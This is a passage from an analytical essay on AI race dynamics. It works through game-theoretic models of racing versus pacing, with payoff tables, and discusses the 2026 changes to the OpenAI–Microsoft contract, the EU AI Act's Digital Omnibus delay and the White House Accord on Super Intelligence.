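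OpenAI and Microsoft ended the conflict by replacing AGI, a disputed event, with fixed dates in their contract, so both now know when their obligations end. In October 2025, Microsoft secured its rights until 2032, even if AGI came sooner. In April 2026, the licence became non-exclusive but kept its 2032 end date (Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* adds that its capped revenue payments will continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Directions on Microsoft (2026) interprets this phrase as ending the condition that payments last until AGI, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports that the AGI clause is gone. There is no longer an independent panel to declare AGI, and Exame notes that OpenAI has no formal duty to announce it.

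Another clause, in OpenAI's charter, commits the company to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". This promise could make a race safer, because a developer that is behind would help the leader instead of cutting corners to catch up. But OpenAI would have to judge whether the rival was safety-conscious and how likely it was to succeed. The rival might have a 70% chance on a loose definition of AGI and a 20% chance on a strict one, and only the loose definition would trigger the promise.

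It is unclear whether the clause still applies. A table in the *November update* from the campaign group Not For Private Gain lists the commitment as surviving OpenAI's restructuring with the rest of the charter, and the text was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. But the principles that OpenAI published in April 2026 contain nothing about stepping aside, as index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* pointed out.

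People also disagree about whether somebody has already won. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report that many people expect AGI within a decade and a few maintain that it has arrived. They cite a 2026 article in *Nature* whose title describes the evidence for human-level intelligence as "clear". A benchmark result alone cannot settle the dispute, because it measures how well a system does the benchmark's tasks, while the charter's definition is about most economically valuable work.

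The goal of a race may also change. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI said they wanted AI labs to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards before each increase. Under such a limit, several labs could reach the permitted maximum, and none could win by going further.

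### The case against a finish line

Arbel and Tokson base their claim that AI competition has no finish line partly on the history of arms races. New weapons gave one country a temporary advantage and then spread to others that could build them. To win permanently, a country would have to conquer its rival, destroy its ability to do AI research, or threaten it credibly enough to keep it subordinate forever. Arbel and Tokson think politicians who mean this by winning should say so openly.

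They expect AI to spread faster than weapons did. One way it could spread is through distillation, training a model on another model's outputs. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of distilling its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. A leader that speeds up therefore gives its followers more to copy.

Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that a few countries have led for decades in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, which chipmakers use for the most advanced chips. They argue that those leads depend on factories, capital and manufacturing know-how, while AI advances spread through papers, public interfaces and staff who change jobs. But they also expect hardware and electricity to end up limiting AI. If that happens, a country that controlled them could keep its lead for the same reasons lithography firms have kept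 theirs.

A more serious reply is that a short lead could become decisive if AI speeds up research. Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that a century of technological progress in a decade "seems likely" if AI scaling continues without an agreed slowdown. At that pace, a country one year behind would be about ten years behind by today's standards. It could not catch up unless copying became much faster too. Some writers conclude that the first state with superintelligence could take over the world. Others doubt it, including the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence. Espionage might also make any lead short-lived.

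Governments may act on the belief that the race has a finish line before anyone knows whether it does. Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. Arbel and Tokson similarly argue that talk of a race can create one, because each country sees the other's investment as a sign of hostility.

Even if a race has no finish line, moving fast may still benefit the competitors. The firms in Hörner's perpetual race compete hard although neither can ever win for good.

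### Whether speed pays

Grace doubts that speed is worthwhile, and objects to two conclusions that people draw from the hurry in AI. One is that developers are justified in imposing heavy burdens on others to win. The other is that trying to coordinate is pointless because rivals are irrevocably committed to racing. Both conclusions hold only if developers' incentives are those of a race.

Developers know more about their own profits than outsiders do, so their hurry is some evidence that hurrying is profitable. But that evidence is weak if they are copying each other, since they could all be making the same mistake.

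Grace must also account for mistaken rivals. At her chess event, a player who learns that the prizes are for checkers should play checkers, whatever the others do. But in a coordination game, a developer who would prefer everyone to pace may have to race if its rival does, even if the rival is mistaken.

In her Trojan horse example, a suspicious city should leave its own horse outside if the soldiers in a horse would attack only the city that lets them in. If they would go on to attack every city, the choice depends on how much danger a second horse adds to the first. A city that expects to be attacked anyway may as well bring in its own horse, which might contain treasure.

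### How the cost of disaster changes the game

Suppose two developers each choose between pacing and racing, and a disaster would cost each of them *C*. If one of them races, the chance of disaster is 20%. If both race, it is 30%. A's payoff stands first:

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 5, 5 | −0.2*C*, 10 − 0.2*C* |
| A races | 10 − 0.2*C*, −0.2*C* | 4 − 0.3*C*, 4 − 0.3*C* |

The prizes stay the same in the next table, and only the cost of disaster changes. It shows A's payoffs.

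| *C* | Pace if B paces | Race if B paces | Pace if B races | Race if B races | Kind of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 6 | −4 | −2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 30 | 5 | 4 | −6 | −5 | Coordination game |
| 50 | 5 | 0 | −10 | −11 | Pacing is best whatever B does |

When *C* reaches 25, pacing becomes the best reply to pacing, and when *C* reaches 40, it also becomes the best reply to racing. Two people who agree about the technology and the prizes can therefore recommend opposite strategies because they disagree about how bad a disaster would be.

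The cutoff of 40 depends on the extra risk from the second racer. A developer who joins a race gains 4 and adds 10 percentage points to the chance of disaster, so joining stops being worthwhile when 0.1*C* exceeds 4. Here is the same cutoff for other levels of risk:

| Chance of disaster if both race | Pacing is the best reply to racing when *C* exceeds |
|---|---|
| 20% | Never |
| 21% | 400 |
| 25% | 80 |
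| 30% | 40 |
| 36% | 25 |

In the top row, the second racer adds no risk. If B races, A gets −0.2*C* from pacing and 4 − 0.2*C* from racing. Racing is better for A by 4 however large *C* is, even if the disaster is human extinction.

A high cost still makes mutual pacing more attractive in that case. At *C* = 30, A should pace only if it is at least 80% confident that B will, but at *C* = 100 it needs to be only 21% confident.

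The result also depends on what a lead is worth. Suppose Arbel and Tokson are right that leads erode, so that before subtracting the expected loss from disaster, a lone racer gets 6 instead of 10 and its rival gets 3 instead of 0. With the original risks of 20% and 30% and *C* = 20, if B paces, A gets 5 from pacing and 2 from racing, and if B races, A gets −1 from pacing and −2 from racing. Pacing is now better for A whatever B does, although the same disaster produced a prisoner's dilemma when the winner took everything.

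### RAND's two games

The same comparisons help explain three recent models that differ on whether fear of disaster can stop a race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for RAND, models two countries that each choose between a baseline speed and an accelerated one. Exactly one country develops AGI and receives *A*, while the other receives *B*. If both choose the same speed, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance is *x*, which is below 50%. If either country accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c*.

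When the other country keeps to the baseline, a country that accelerates gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than *c* and a coordination game if it is smaller. For example, with *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 25%, the gain is 0.25 × 8 = 2. If both countries keep to the baseline, each gets 6. If only one accelerates, it gets 8 − *c* and the other gets 4 − *c*. If both accelerate, each gets 6 − *c*.

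Against an accelerating rival, accelerating is better by 2 at every *c*. The country that stays at the baseline bears the full cost even if it reaches AGI first. Abraham and colleagues conclude that a country will always want to accelerate if it expects its rival to, and they recommend ways for countries to verify each other's restraint. With these numbers, a country needs confidence of 2/*c* in its rival's restraint to hold back itself, which is 67% when the cost is 3 but only 20% when it is 10.

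Abraham and colleagues list the fixed cost among their model's limitations and note that the game would change if a second accelerating country added risk. They also dismiss the game of chicken, in which each side wants to do the opposite of the other, because in their model it would require unrealistic conditions, such as a benefit from disaster. Chicken can arise without such conditions if a second racer adds risk. In the earlier example, if a second racer doubled the risk from 20% to 40% and *C* was between 20 and 25, each developer would want to race only if the other paced.

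A second version of the RAND model lasts for many rounds, with some chance that AGI arrives in each. Until it does, countries earn income from ordinary AI progress. Suppose each country must keep to one speed throughout, and the gain from accelerating is 2 and the cost is 1, which would make a single round a prisoner's dilemma. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving each round, both countries can stay at the baseline only if doing so earns at least 1 more per round in ordinary income than accelerating alone. If the chance is 10%, a difference of 0.11 is enough. The less likely AGI is to arrive in any given round, the more the game depends on ordinary income, and if AGI could never arrive, only that income would matter.

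### Tan's suicide region

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the economist David Tan, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. Two players are waiting to deploy an AGI worth *V*. The first to deploy pays *I* and takes the whole prize if the AGI is safe, which has probability π. If it is unsafe, both players lose *D*. The payoffs are

deploying first: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

following: −(1 − π)*D*.

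The expected loss from disaster appears in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. Players deploy as soon as *V* exceeds *I*/π, whatever the size of *D*. Deploying first is profitable only above a higher threshold, (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. The "suicide region" is the range between the two thresholds, where players deploy even though they expect a loss.

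These are the results for an 80% chance of safety and an investment of 8. The payoffs are for an AGI worth 20.

| Cost *D* | Payoff from deploying first | Payoff from following | Players deploy above | First to deploy breaks even at | Both players together break even at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −12 | −20 | 10 | 35 | 60 |
| 200 | −32 | −40 | 10 | 60 | 110 |

Doubling the cost of disaster leaves the advantage of deploying first at 8 and makes the suicide region twice as wide.

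The table omits the case in which nobody deploys. If waiting together is worth 0, a player who trusts its rival to wait should wait too, since 0 is better than −12. The suicide region then looks more like a coordination game than an inescapable trap. Tan partly accepts this, writing that a leader who can verify that its rival cannot deploy will return to ordinary cost-benefit reasoning. But he assumes the race is already under way, with the rival's acceleration as the default, whereas Abraham and colleagues model the decision to start. The cancellation therefore shows that fear of disaster will not stop a player who expects to be beaten, but it doesn't show that both players must expect to be beaten.

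It also requires both players to be equally safe. Suppose each believes that its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance. With *D* = 100, deploying first then has an additional benefit of 10, because it keeps the system the player considers more dangerous from coming first. That exceeds the investment of 8, so each would deploy even a system with no commercial value. Tan calls this extra incentive the saviour premium, and it grows with *D*. A player who considers its rival safer has less incentive to deploy first. If it gives itself 70% and its rival 80%, its threshold rises from about 11 to 26, and a worse disaster would raise it further. OpenAI's promise to assist a safety-conscious rival was meant for a similar situation.

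Tan proposes either making players forfeit a deposit if they deploy without safety certification or making the winner share the prize. For *D* = 100, he calculates that a liability of 200 would raise the deployment threshold to 60, where deployment stops being a loss for the two players together. He says this would eliminate the suicide region, but his equations don't quite support that, because the liability also raises the leader's own break-even point to 85. Players would still deploy at an expected private loss between 60 and 85. Sharing the prize works better, because if the follower gets 42% of it, the deployment threshold and the leader's break-even point are both 60. Tan concedes that nobody could post a deposit of twice the cost of global ruin, but he thinks a smaller one would still help.

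### Four worlds and a moratorium

The philosopher Edward Roussel and his colleagues argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in each state's own interest if a disaster would be bad enough. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racer wins, a judgement based on expert surveys. Pausing carries no risk but is slower. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe harms both states by *C*, which can be larger than 1.

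In the model by Roussel and colleagues, luck partly determines the winner, through the same formula that Emery-Xu and colleagues used. The amount of luck is σ, and the decisiveness of the race is 1/σ. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their equations one of the two states always wins.

They find four kinds of outcome, which they call worlds:

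- In Preemption, the only equilibrium is for both states to race.
- In Trust, both pausing and both racing are equilibria.
- In Safe Harmony, both pause.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses and the state that is behind races.

For two equally capable states with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, Preemption holds when *C* is below 1.6, Trust when it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and Safe Harmony when it is above 8.9. Subversion requires a gap in capability. If one state leads by 0.2 and *C* is 2, the leader pauses and still wins 62% of the time. The other state races because it would have only a 12% chance of winning if it paused.

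The upper cutoff exists because a state that pauses sometimes beats a racing rival and builds a safe system instead. A second racer removes that possibility. The less luck there is, the less often a paused state would have won, and the less risk a second racer adds:

| Luck σ | Risk with one racer | Risk with two racers | Pausing is the best reply to pausing above | Pausing is the best reply to racing above |
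|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10.2% | 15% | *C* = 0.8 | *C* = 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 12.3% | 15% | *C* = 1.6 | *C* = 8.9 |
| 0.05 | 14.3% | 15% | *C* = 2.2 | *C* = 53 |

As σ approaches 0, a lone racer is certain to win, the second racer adds no risk, and racing is always the best response to racing, as in the RAND model.

Under the model's "moratorium", both states pause, but one of them still builds superintelligence and wins. The model therefore compares a careful race with a reckless one. A ban that left both states without superintelligence would have different payoffs.

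Roussel and colleagues also argue that states are coming to see a disaster as more harmful. They cite the creation of government safety institutes, the Biden order that Trump later rescinded, and polling in which 64% of Americans said superintelligence should wait until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But public concern does not show how harmful a government assumes a disaster would be when it makes its own decisions.

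### How far added risk explains the disagreement

The models differ most when the cost of disaster is very high:

| Model | Does a second racer add risk? | Can both sides hold back? | Effect of a very high cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | No | Yes | Holding back together and racing together are both stable |
| Tan | No | Not in the comparison that sets the threshold | None on when players deploy |
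| Roussel and colleagues | Yes, if there is luck | Yes | Both pause |

Abraham and colleagues and Roussel and colleagues reach different results because they make different assumptions about added risk. Changing that assumption alone turns a coordination game into one where pausing is always best. Abraham and colleagues disagree with Tan because Tan treats the rival's racing as given. Added risk does not explain this disagreement, since the shared loss cancels out in both models when a rival is already racing. Fudenberg and Koh's finding that a high hazard rules out racing depends on a leader's ability to hold back the frontier, not on added risk.

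Whether a second racer adds risk in practice depends partly on whether the race has a finish line. In all three models, the contest ends with the first AGI or superintelligence, so the loser never builds a dangerous system of its own. But if Arbel and Tokson are right that there is no finish line, both sides will keep building. If each new system has an independent 20% chance of causing a disaster, one system from each developer brings the total risk to 36%, compared with 20% from a lone racer. In the earlier example, this increase makes pacing the best reply to racing once *C* exceeds 25.

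But the added risk doesn't keep growing. If each developer builds five systems, the second racer adds 22 percentage points to the chance of disaster, but if each builds twenty, the second racer adds only 1 point, because a lone racer would already have an almost 99% chance of causing a disaster. A developer who paces alone therefore does little to prevent a disaster unless something eventually stops its rival.

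## Rules changed from outside while the race is under way

A law could stop a rival, and a modeller can include one in a race in two ways. The simpler way is to compare what players do in two fixed games, one with the law and one without. The penalty for racing in the first section worked like this, as does Han and colleagues' analysis of when to regulate. The alternative is a single game in which players expect that the law may change. The two approaches can give different answers, because a developer that expects a law next year may act differently this year.

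Much less work exists on the second approach. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) lists how to model evolving legal systems among its open questions. The simplest case needs only one formula.

### The value of a regime that may end

Suppose a firm earns *f* a year under the present rules and discounts the future at a rate *r*. A new rule arrives at a rate μ, which works like the hazard rate of a disaster, and from then on the firm is worth *W*. If *V* is the firm's value today, its owners need a yearly return of *rV*. They get *f* in earnings plus, at rate μ, a change in value from *V* to *W*:

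*rV* = *f* + μ(*W* − *V*), so *V* = (*f* + μ*W*) / (*r* + μ).

*W* would be 0 after a shared disaster, but a law usually leaves the firm with something, and the amount may depend on what the firm did beforehand.

In an invented example, *r* is 0.1, racing earns 10 a year, and restraint earns 8. After the new rule, a firm that raced is worth 10 because it must rebuild its systems to comply, while a firm that held back is worth 40.

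| Rate μ | Average wait for the rule | Value of racing | Value of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No rule expected | 100 | 80 |
| 0.02 | 50 years | 85 | 73 |
| 0.067 | 15 years | 64 | 64 |
| 0.2 | 5 years | 40 | 53 |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 25 | 47 |

Both values have the same denominator, so restraint is better when 8 + 40μ exceeds 10 + 10μ, which happens once μ passes about 0.067. At that rate, the rule has only a 6.5% chance of arriving within a year. In the fixed game without the rule, racing is worth 100 and restraint 80; in the fixed game with it, racing is worth 10 and restraint 40. Someone who compared only these two games might advise the firm to race until the rule arrived. At μ = 0.2, that advice would leave the firm about 13 worse off than restraint would.

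The same reasoning applies to the prisoner's dilemma in the first section, if its points are yearly payoffs. Racing earns 1 more than pacing, whatever the other developer does. Suppose a permanent penalty of 1.5 a year for racing arrives at rate μ, and developers cannot change course afterwards. The penalty applies to a share μ/(*r* + μ) of the discounted future. With *r* = 0.1, pacing becomes the best choice once 1.5μ/(0.1 + μ) exceeds 1, which happens when μ exceeds 0.2. If developers expect a law with this penalty in less than five years on average, pacing is their best choice even before the law passes.

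The formula holds μ fixed, although firms have reasons to influence it. In the first example, cutting μ from 0.2 to 0.02 would raise the value of a racing firm by 45 and that of a restrained firm by 20. Both would gain from delaying the rule, but the racing firm could afford to spend more than twice as much on lobbying. An accident caused by racing might raise μ.

### Why the past has to matter

An expected rule affects a firm today only if what the firm does now changes its position later. If a firm could race until the day the law arrived, then switch and still be worth 40, it would race at every value of μ. The example therefore assumes that racing has a lasting effect on the firm, such as leaving it without safety records that would take years to assemble.

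The firm will hold back only if it also expects the rule to last. Suppose its choice is permanent and the rule cuts earnings to 1 a year for a racing firm and 4 for a restrained one. If the rule is permanent too, these earnings are worth 10 and 40, as before. If governments repeal the rule after four years on average and may later bring it back, restraint pays only when μ is above 0.23. The firm then holds back only if it expects the rule within about four years, instead of 15. American developers have already seen one president rescind another's safety order, so they have reason to doubt that a new order would last.

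Some laws favour whoever already leads. A government might license only firms with a proven system, or exempt systems already on sale (grandfathering). Under such a law, the later values are swapped, so a firm that raced is worth 40 and one that held back is worth 10. Racing is now better at every μ, and its advantage grows from 20 at μ = 0, when nobody expects a rule, to 27 at μ = 0.2. Expecting such a law can also start a race. If racing earned only 8 a year and restraint 10, a firm that expected no law would hold back, but it would race once μ passed 0.067.

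### A European deadline that moved

The timing of a law can remain uncertain even after legislators pass it, as the European Union's AI Act shows. The Act took effect in stages from 2024, and its duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, were due to apply on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. This law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028.

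For eight months, companies knew the date in the law but not whether it would be postponed. A constant μ describes this badly, because the uncertainty was about one particular date. Suppose preparing early costs a company 4. If the company waits and the date is not postponed, it has to rush, which costs 10. If the date is postponed, complying later costs 3, because technical standards will exist by then. With a probability *q* of postponement, waiting costs 10 − 7*q* on average, so it is cheaper than preparing early only if *q* is above about 86%.

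Companies had some reason to expect a delay. The IT lawyer Joerg Heidrich thought the August 2026 deadline had been practically impossible to meet, according to The Decoder's report on the political agreement, *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*. But negotiators had missed an earlier target in April, and even after they agreed, Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* described pressure to complete formal adoption quickly. A company that had stopped preparing would have risked breaking the rules if the vote had slipped by a few weeks.

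The official reasons for the change, given in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), are that technical standards were late and that member states were slow to set up the bodies that check compliance. Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen denied that the EU was backing down, while TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* also mentions media reports of lobbying by large technology firms. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes mostly cosmetic and thinks they only gave the EU more time.

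The new dates do not depend on whether the standards are ready, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to count on another extension. But the old date was also fixed, and a company that saw it postponed in the final week might reasonably give the new dates less weight.

The Act also has a grandfathering rule. According to Legal 500, a high-risk system that is on the market before the relevant date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, and systems meant for public authorities are treated separately. Suppose a company can either release a fully tested recruitment system in March 2028 or rush it out in November 2027 and lose 8 through defects. The system earns 10 a year until March 2033, and complying with the duties costs 3 a year.

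| Rules | Total from rushing | Total from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| No new duties | 45 | 50 |
| Duties for every system | 30 | 35 |
| Duties, with older systems exempt | 45 | 35 |

Rushing is worthwhile only because of the exemption. If the company expected to redesign the system in March 2029, rushing would bring in 33 and would no longer be worthwhile. Developers revise AI systems often, so the incentive to rush may be weaker in practice than the exemption's wording suggests.

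The postponed duties depend on what a system is for, and they don't limit how fast a laboratory trains new models. According to Legal 500, developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. The delay is therefore good evidence that expected rules can change, but it reveals little about how fast frontier laboratories are racing. Not every change relaxed the law. From December 2026, the Omnibus bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images.

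### A race with and without a common rule

Gan takes the first approach and compares two fixed games. Both cover a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In one game, three labs race, and each chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research. In the other, a common rule sets the same share for all three. Safety research gets 5% of each lab's computing power, and the rest goes to serving customers.

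A catastrophe at any of the three labs destroys the value of all three. If none happens, each lab keeps its own business, and one lab also wins a commercial prize worth as much as the three businesses combined. Finishing early improves a lab's chance of winning the prize. A lab that finishes a year before two rivals tied with each other wins it 55% of the time.

Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate. In Gan's calibration, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by 64%. But labs that slow down also spend longer with systems that are already dangerous. Gan combines the two effects in the "value of a month", the net cut in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay. A cut of one percentage point raises the chance of survival by about 1% of its previous level.

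A racing lab accepts a month of delay only if it cuts the hazard by about 8.3%. Finishing a month sooner raises the lab's payoff by 2.75%, of which 0.25% comes from discounting and about 2.5% from better odds of winning the prize. The lab also counts only a third of the hazard its speed creates, because the other two labs bear the rest. Gan calls this the hazard externality, and it triples the required cut from 2.75% to about 8.3%. Under a common rule, a cut of 0.25% is enough. All labs arrive together, so delay doesn't change any lab's odds of winning, and the hazard to all three labs counts.

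Gan separates the contest for the prize from the hazard externality by removing each in turn. The takeoff length in the third row follows from his formula for arrival dates.

| Case | Hazard cut needed for a month's delay | Computing power for research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed does not affect the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
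| Each lab counts all the hazard from its own research | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest accounts for 63 of those points, or 91%, if it is done first, but only 39% of the reduction if the hazard externality is removed first. The order matters because the two effects multiply. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard behaves as if every gain from speed, including the prize, were three times as large. Averaged over both orders, removing the contest accounts for 65% of the reduction.

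In Gan's model, if only one lab adopts the common rule's research share, its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as the rule achieves. Publishing all capability findings immediately and in full would slow every lab as much as the rule would, because no lab could get ahead and each would bear the full hazard that its research adds. Gan concedes that real releases come late, leave some research private, and also reach foreign rivals.

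### How much the 18 and 69 months depend on assumptions

The model's inputs of 18 months and a 75% chance of catastrophe come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan describes them as a scenario, not as estimates. He also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, and sets the prize's sensitivity to speed so that the model reproduces that share. The contest therefore accounts for whatever part of the share discounting and the hazard externality do not. Gan acknowledges that this choice largely determines how much the contest contributes to the gap between the 8.3% and 0.25% thresholds.

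The result is less clear at lower levels of danger. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the common rule still reduces it to about 4%, but the contest explains only 44% of the difference on average. If racing carries a chance below about 12%, no value for the sensitivity to speed makes labs choose the assumed 50%, because discounting and the hazard externality alone push them past it. The median estimates in the surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites are 5 to 10%, although they are not specific to a fast takeoff.

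The model's 69 months result from a rule that is close to a ban on capability research. Capability still advances under this rule because computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs do, growing about 2,900-fold over the 69 months. If labs stopped training stronger models, investors might not pay for that growth. A milder rule that delays the finish by at most a year gives a takeoff of 30 months and a 47% chance of catastrophe. The common rule maximises the labs' joint profits, so it doesn't account for harm to other people or the benefits of AI to customers.

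Each lab also chooses its research share once and cannot change it. In the racing case, three quarters of the hazard falls in the second half of the capability scale, which labs cross in the last three months, so a lab that could revise its plans might race early and slow down near the end. It might also respond to a rival pulling ahead, a new law, or the prospect of one. Gan's comparison therefore measures the effect of a rule in force from the start, and cannot show how labs would behave while waiting for it.

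### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to keep the models from breaking into other systems. An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator will each check whether these controls work. An independent board committee will receive the reports and make sure that problems are fixed.

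The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

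In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race. It leaves each lab free to choose its research share, and a lab gains as much from speed as it did before. Racing labs therefore still spend half their computing power on research. Audits could lower the risk by another route, if they led labs to do more safety work, but labs would respond by racing harder:

| Effect of the audits on every lab | Research share when racing | Chance of catastrophe when racing |
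|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% |
| Safety research becomes 25% more productive | 61% | 66% |
| Safety research rises from 5% to 25% of computing power | 75% | 54% |

In the middle row, the risk would have fallen to 63% if labs had kept their old pace. A common rule and the larger safety share in the bottom row would together reduce it to 4%.

The accord does not slow the race in Gan's model. This follows almost directly from how he sets up the game, because the accord changes none of the quantities that determine a lab's choice of speed. The model has no auditor who could find a fault serious enough to make a board halt a training run, and Gan says the model does not measure how well monitoring and oversight work. His result is a reason to doubt that audits will weaken the incentive to go fast, but an auditor's findings could still slow a particular lab.

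The accord may also change which laws developers expect, since its text says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The federal government had already sent mixed signals that year. In June, Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release. OpenAI published its own proposal for a federal framework a day later, and *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that a bipartisan draft bill appeared alongside it. In August, the main developers met officials to clear up confusion about the rules, but *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the government was not publishing them, so smaller labs had to guess at the current rules as well as future ones.

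Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as moving in the opposite direction from the June order. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But on 4 October Trump announced a federal task force due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, so the rules could change again.

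If Congress turned the accord's four commitments into law, companies that already had auditors would have an advantage over those without them. A company that had raced would be no worse off than one that had held back, if both had passed their audits. In the regime formula, the two values of *W* would be about equal, so expecting such a law would give developers no reason to slow down, however likely it was. They would slow down in advance only if they expected a law that limited speed or counted past racing against them. The accord could make that kind of law less likely by persuading politicians that the industry can police itself, or more likely if the audits uncover serious failures.

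## Rules changed by the competitors themselves

AI developers write policies for themselves, make agreements with rivals, and ask governments for new laws or exemptions from old ones. A developer therefore plays at two levels. At the lower level, it decides how fast to train its next model, and at the upper level, it tries to change the choices available to it and its rivals, or the payoffs of those choices.

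### Moves that alter the game

Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990), a study of how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries, separates three levels of rules. Operational rules cover daily decisions, such as where a boat may fish. Collective-choice rules settle who can change the operational rules and how. Constitutional rules settle who can change the collective-choice rules. For AI, a cap on the computing power used in a training run would be an operational rule. If a council of laboratories set the cap by majority vote, its voting procedure would be a collective-choice rule. Antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors, would act at the constitutional level by determining whether the laboratories could form the council.

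Nomic, a game that the philosopher Peter Suber published in 1982, is played mainly by changing its rules. On each turn a player proposes a rule change, everyone votes on it, and the player throws a die for points. At first a change needs a unanimous vote, but after two rounds a majority is enough. Sixteen of the 29 starting rules have extra protection, which the players can remove by unanimous vote. The first player to reach 100 points wins, unless the players have changed that rule. But if nobody can determine for certain whether a move is legal, the first player unable to complete a turn wins.

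A rule that players can rewrite lasts only while those with the power to replace it prefer to keep it. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) applies to AI the work of the economist Masahiko Aoki, who compared two views of institutions and wanted to reconcile them. On one view, an institution is the form of a game, including its laws and contracts; on the other, it is an equilibrium that the players produce. A cap that every laboratory could abandon without penalty would hold only under the conditions that support Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium.

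### Keeping a bad rule for fear of the next one

Players who look ahead may refuse a change that would benefit them immediately. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2012), in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs*, studied groups whose current decisions also determine who makes later ones. They concluded that people often resist efficient reforms because of the further changes those reforms would lead to.

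Suppose the leading AI laboratory can block any change to the current rules, A. Rule B would create a safety council in which smaller laboratories have a majority. That majority would then adopt rule C, which permanently places strict limits on the leader. The leader gets 5 a period under A, 7 under B and 2 under C. If B lasts one period, accepting it is worth 7 + 2δ/(1 − δ) to the leader, where δ is its discount factor, and keeping A is worth 5/(1 − δ). Accepting B is better only if 7 − 5δ > 5, which means δ < 0.4. A leader with δ = 0.9 therefore keeps A, although it would prefer B if B could last.

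If B lasts *n* periods, the condition becomes δⁿ < 0.4:

| Periods before C replaces B | Leader accepts B if its discount factor is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.91 |

A fourth rule can reverse the leader's decision. Suppose C would give power to a government that would immediately impose rule D, and the smaller laboratories get 4 a period from B, 6 from C and 0 from D. Moving to C would bring them 6 once and then nothing, so they stay at B if their discount factor is above one third. The leader can foresee this, so it accepts B. Acemoglu and colleagues make the general point that an arrangement can be stable because the alternatives that powerful people prefer to it are themselves unstable. Their theory assumes that everyone knows the possible rules and who will decide under each.

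### Promises when power is shifting

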